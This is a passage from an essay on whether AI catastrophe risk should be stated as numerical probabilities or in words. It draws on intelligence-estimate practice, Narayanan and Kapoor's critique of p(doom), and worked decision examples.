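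The last part of the rewritten version follows *Analytic Confidence* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2017), which divides confidence into the reliability of the evidence, the range of reasonable opinion, and how far new information could change the estimate. These can vary separately. For example, an official gains little by waiting if the evidence is weak and nobody expects it to improve. The researcher here expects two years of safety research to change her estimate a great deal, which gives the official a reason to fund that research and to put off any decision that would be hard to reverse.

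## Does the argument answer the charge that AI risk numbers are unreliable?

Readers of the rewritten sentence learn what the researcher believes, but not whether she is right. The studies of misread phrases have the same limit, since people would understand "60–90%" better than "likely" even if the writer had picked the numbers at random. So the argument that numbers communicate better than words could be correct even if the estimates of AI risk are worthless.

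A blog post called *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's why* illustrates the difference. Its author had earlier given probabilities to eleven claims about AI and combined them into a risk of about 37.5%. This seemed far too high, so the author reduced it to 3.38% to allow for bias and for factors the model had missed. A year later the figure was 17.42%. Readers can follow these steps and object to any of them, which they couldn't do with "a serious risk". But the two decimal places are hard to take seriously when the adjustment for bias and missing factors cut the first result to an eleventh of its size.

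Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* contrasts p(doom) with a calculation from 1662, when John Graunt used parish records to work out that about 36 of every 100 children born in London would die before their sixth birthday. Anyone with the same records could repeat his calculation, but nobody has records from which to calculate a p(doom) of 17.42%.

### How a number can lend authority to a guess

Narayanan and Kapoor made this objection in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (AI as Normal Technology, 2024), the essay Metaculus replied to. They imagine announcing an 80% chance that aliens will land on Earth within ten years, which nobody would take seriously without asking for evidence. But most probabilities people see come from a sound method, so Narayanan and Kapoor think people tend to trust a risk estimate more when it contains a number, even if the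 number is a guess.

Even a disaster that nobody has recorded can have a well-founded probability. Astronomers can extrapolate from thousands of small asteroid impacts to the rare large ones, and use data from nuclear tests to work out how large an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin harvests. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have no such physical model to make up for the lack of past cases.

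In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, those judgments varied widely. A quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25% or less. Three-quarters of the superforecasters put it at 1% or less. Narayanan and Kapoor read the forecasters' written reasons and found mostly the kind of speculation anyone might offer, with no quantitative models behind it.

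They describe experts turning vague fears into precise-looking numbers, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. This bewildered experts, so the figure apparently meant something different to them than it did to her.

It is less clear that numbers give people too much confidence in a guess. In the experiments on national security officials, percentages did not make the officials more willing to act, but they had read that the judgments were subjective. Headlines often omit that warning. In September 2026, Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) listed p(doom) figures of 99.99% from the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, around 20% from Elon Musk, and 10–20% from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI. It also quoted Hinton's view that anyone who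 gives such a probability "is really just making a wild guess". Hinton evidently agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about where the numbers come from, though he still gives one. A reader who saw only "10–20%" would not know that he considers it a guess.

### The same objection in intelligence work

Lowenthal also worried that numbers in intelligence reports could convey "a degree of precision that does not exist". The National Intelligence Council made a similar remark about rigour in a note on wording in *Prospects for Iraq's Stability* (National Intelligence Council, 2007).

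But words can imply rigour too. In the same document, the National Intelligence Council judged that a rapid withdrawal of American and allied forces would "almost certainly" lead to much more sectarian conflict in Iraq. That is a very strong claim about something that had not happened, and it came with the authority of sixteen agencies. Leaving out the percentage made the claim harder to check but no less strong.

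One response from within the intelligence profession is to give the probability and admit that the evidence is poor. *The 2007 National Intelligence Estimate on Iran's Nuclear Intentions and Capabilities*, a case study that the CIA published, argues in an appendix that an analyst with low confidence can still be explicit about the odds. In the Iran estimate itself, the agencies came close to doing this in words when they assessed "with low confidence" that Iran had "probably" imported some material usable in a nuclear weapon.

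According to the appendix, analysts should also give serious consequences as much attention as likely ones. Friedman and Zeckhauser searched 379 declassified National Intelligence Estimates for this style of analysis and found one example, a 1990 estimate on the crisis in the Soviet Union. On a single page, the estimate set out four scenarios for the next year, each with a rough probability, and gave the most likely one no more space than the others.

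Narayanan and Kapoor's main complaint is that a government needs a better reason than someone's hunch before it imposes burdens on people who don't share the hunch. Adding "with low confidence" to an estimate of a 5% risk of AI catastrophe doesn't answer that complaint.

### "Negligible" is an estimate too

Defenders of numbers reply that the critics also estimate probabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that help "even if the risk is negligible", and they say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. Both are claims about probability, but neither gives a figure. They come closer to giving one when they say that Khan's 15% is about a thousand times higher than anything they would call techno-optimist, which puts their limit for an optimist at roughly 0.015%.

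Friedman and colleagues make this point more generally about foreign policy. They argue that nobody can coherently support a decision without believing that it is likely enough to succeed for the expected benefits to outweigh the expected costs. The same would hold for a decision to do nothing. A reader commenting on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay made a similar complaint. The reader asked how they can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary if the risk is so uncertain, and whether policies shouldn't also work well if the risk is high.

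Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that they have no duty to estimate anything. They hold that the state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so the burden of proof falls on whoever wants the restriction. A critic can call the case for a restriction unproven without claiming that the risk is low, just as a juror can vote to acquit without believing that the accused is innocent.

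This is a good answer to the charge of inconsistency, at least when the critic calls the risk "unproven" without also calling it "negligible". But a standard of proof still involves a probability. Friedman and colleagues observe that even "beyond a reasonable doubt" is a vague probabilistic standard. Courts set it high because convicting an innocent person is worse than freeing a guilty one. With AI, people disagree about which mistake would be worse, so they disagree about how much proof to demand.

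### A measure that pays above 0.2%

An invented decision shows what a number can and can't do here. Suppose a measure costs 1 unit and halves the chance of a disaster that would cost 1,000 units. If the chance of the disaster is *p*, the measure saves on average

0.5 × *p* × 1,000 = 500*p*

It is worth buying if 500*p* is more than 1, that is, if *p* is above 0.2%.

An adviser who says only that the disaster is "very unlikely" has not told the government whether she puts its probability above or below 0.2%. On the American intelligence scale, the phrase means 5–20%, which would make the measure well worth its cost. On the climate panel's scale, it means 0–10%, which includes probabilities both above and below 0.2%. If she is not using a scale, the government has to guess what she means.

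Percentages would not settle the matter either. Suppose the government asks several advisers and gets estimates from 0.01% to 20%. The measure costs 1 unit and saves 0.05 units at the lowest estimate and 100 at the highest. The government could combine the estimates, but the result depends on the method. The ordinary average of the two extremes is about 10%, while the geometric mean, which is the square root of their product, is about 0.45%. The measure is worthwhile at either figure. If it cost 5 units, though, it would be worthwhile only above 1%, so the government should adopt it if it uses the ordinary average but not if it uses the geometric mean.

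Even so, the advisers can use the numbers to see which of their disagreements matter. Two advisers at 1% and 20% are far apart, but both should buy the measure, so they don't need to resolve their difference first. Advisers at 0.01% and 1% do, because their estimates lead to different decisions, and they can go through their reasoning to find where it diverges. If the advisers had said only "very unlikely" and "a real risk", nobody could tell which of these two disputes they were having.

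The advisers may also discover that probability is not their main disagreement. The break-even point is the cost divided by the expected saving if the disaster were otherwise certain. If the measure removed only a fiftieth of the risk instead of half, it would pay only above

1 / (0.02 × 1,000) = 5%

and an adviser who put the risk at 3% would change sides without having changed her estimate. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the effects of AI policies are uncertain in direction as well as size. They think, for instance, that limiting who can obtain powerful AI might make catastrophes more likely. If they are right, no estimate of the risk, however high, could justify such limits as a way of reducing it.

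### Policies that help at any probability

Since Narayanan and Kapoor think probabilities of AI risk "lack meaningful epistemic foundations", they would avoid this calculation. They recommend policies that help, or at least do no harm, whether or not their view of AI is correct. Their examples include early warning systems, duties to report harmful incidents, whistleblower protection and more research on risks.

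Suppose the invented decision includes a policy of this kind, a reporting rule that also costs 1 unit, prevents 1.2 units of ordinary harm such as fraud, and reduces the chance of the disaster by a hundredth. Its net gain is 0.2 + 10*p*, which is positive whatever *p* is.

| Chance of the disaster | Net gain from the measure that halves it | Net gain from the reporting rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | −0.95 | 0.2 |
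| 0.2% | 0 | 0.22 |
| 1% | 4 | 0.3 |
| 20% | 99 | 2.2 |

A government with no idea of the probability can safely adopt the reporting rule, and people who disagree about the risk can all support it. But if the true chance is 20%, a government that adopts only the reporting rule gives up most of the protection it could have had. A government that adopts the rule still has to decide about the other measure, and that decision depends on the probability.

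Narayanan and Kapoor accept that some policies can't satisfy everyone. For example, they think releasing AI models openly would make society more resilient if AI develops like earlier technologies, but might make a superintelligence harder to control. They advise governments to pursue such policies cautiously for now and to be ready to change course. That advice seems to assume that an uncontrollable superintelligence is fairly unlikely, or at least that there would be enough warning to reverse the policy. So they still estimate the risk, even if only as a rough range.

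### "Possible", with no odds attached

Kent's unmodified "possible" lets a writer warn of a danger without claiming to know its odds. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view of the evidence fairly well, and the contingency planning Kent hoped the word would prompt resembles the resilience they recommend.

The National Intelligence Council made a similar distinction in 2007. It used "may be" when it could not assess the likelihood because information was missing or fragmentary. It used "we cannot rule out" for an event it considered unlikely, or even remote, but too serious to leave out. By that convention, "AI may cause a catastrophe" would give no estimate and "we cannot rule out a catastrophe" would give a low one. Few readers would notice the difference without the Council's definitions.

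Kent warned that readers might not respond to "possible" if analysts had dulled them with many possibilities of little consequence. A government also can't set priorities by knowing only that a danger is possible. An alien landing is possible too, and would be at least as momentous as an AI catastrophe. An official who plans for an AI catastrophe but not for aliens must think that AI is the more probable danger, or the easier one to prepare for. Calling the catastrophe "possible" is an honest description of what the official knows for certain, but it leaves out the comparison that guided the decision.

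### A range with no best estimate

Someone who finds "possible" too vague and 5% too precise could give an imprecise probability. This is a range, such as 0.01–20%, given without saying that any value inside it is more plausible than another. The researcher's "2–10%, with 5% as my best estimate" is different because it favors one value.

Some people who like quantifying uncertainty still think that ordinary probabilities are poorly suited to AI catastrophe. *Unprecedented catastrophes have non-canonical probabilities*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that a p(doom) of 15% differs in structure from the probability that a bridge will collapse. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) accepts that experts' subjective judgments may be the best evidence available. But he points out that policymakers don't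 have to ask for those judgments as probabilities, and he recommends other tools for handling uncertainty.

An imprecise probability can guide a decision only when combined with a rule for choosing. With a range of 0.01–20%, the expected loss in the invented decision is between 0.1 and 200 units without the measure. With the measure, the expected loss plus the measure's cost is between 1.05 and 101 units. A cautious government would compare the worst cases, 200 and 101, and buy the measure. A government that acts only if every probability in the range favours action would not buy it, because at 0.01% the measure costs more than it saves.

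Choosing between these rules means deciding who bears the burden of proof, which is what already divides Narayanan and Kapoor from their opponents. A forecaster who has no best estimate is more honest giving a wide range than inventing an estimate. But readers given only a range tend to settle on the part that suits their existing views, so a range may do little to bring the two sides together.

### How far a track record reaches

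These alternatives would be less attractive if forecasters could show that they estimate AI risk well. The best evidence of skill comes from the Good Judgment Project, where people made forecasts an average of 76 days before a question closed. Friedman and colleagues say that findings from one field do not apply directly to another. They add that foreign policy is unusually hard to forecast, so if precise numbers are useful there, they may also be useful in medicine, law and climate science, which often have better data. This reasoning doesn't extend to AI catastrophe, which has worse data than foreign policy.

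Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no track record could reveal a habit of overestimating rare events. They imagine one forecaster who always states the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. They calculate that if the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, it would take around a hundred million questions for the first forecaster to have a 95% chance of scoring better on the logarithmic score, and around a trillion on the Brier score.

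These totals are so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, most of the luck would cancel out, and by a rough calculation about 100,000 questions would be enough under either score. That is still too many to be practical, but a test consisting only of rare events would need far fewer. If a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events, and 1% is right every time, the chance that none of them happens is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So a few hundred suitable questions could be enough to identify a forecaster who routinely says 1% when the truth is one in a million, but not to show whether she makes the same mistake about AI.

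Forecasting skill may not carry over even between closely related questions. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, published an essay predicting AI's development up to 2026. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor call his predictions about the technology "eerily accurate" but say his predictions about its effects on society mostly got the direction wrong, which he conceded. This is one person's record as his opponents describe it. But an AI catastrophe is an effect on society, so his weaker record is the relevant one for forecasting it.

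### What would each side accept as evidence?

Supporters of numerical estimates would count people's records on near-term AI questions as evidence that their risk estimates are reliable, and the reply from Metaculus did so. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that a good record of predicting AI milestones is evidence that someone will predict later milestones well, but they do not accept it as evidence that the person will estimate the risk of extinction well. They would welcome more forecasts of AI's economic and political effects.

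Narayanan and Kapoor also give little weight to new models. They argue that AI will change society gradually even if its abilities grow fast. In the 2025 guide, written after the release of GPT-5 had disappointed many people, they told readers that neither the disappointment nor a breakthrough the next day would be a reason to change their minds about this thesis. They want evidence of how quickly people and firms adopt AI, and of whether AI agents are good enough to have large effects in the real world. They think governments should prepare to react quickly instead of relying on "the false comfort of prediction".

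In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Asterisk, November 2025), a joint article by both sides, Kapoor and colleagues expect that, unless strong artificial general intelligence arrives first, AI will get nearly maximum scores on existing tests by 2028 but still fail at some routine real-world tasks through at least 2029. Anyone can check these predictions within a few years. But because both sides made them, the results would not favour either side, though failed predictions would embarrass both.

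A useful test needs an event that the two sides give different probabilities. *AI 2027* predicts that progress will accelerate sharply around the time that AI systems automate AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI can remove the obstacles to its deployment by improving its own design. Suppose both sides agreed on a measure of economic change over the two years after such automation, and the first side gave a large jump a 60% chance while the second gave it 5%. If the jump came, an observer should multiply the odds in favour of the first side's view by twelve. If it didn't, the observer should cut those odds to about two-fifths of their earlier value, since the first side had given that result a 40% chance and the second 95%.

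Narayanan and Kapoor might decline to give a number, because they think forecasting detailed scenarios is meaningful only to people who already share the *AI 2027* worldview. If they did take part, the result would be evidence about how fast AI transforms an economy. A fast transformation could still be safe, so the two sides would then have to say how much their estimates of catastrophe depend on speed.
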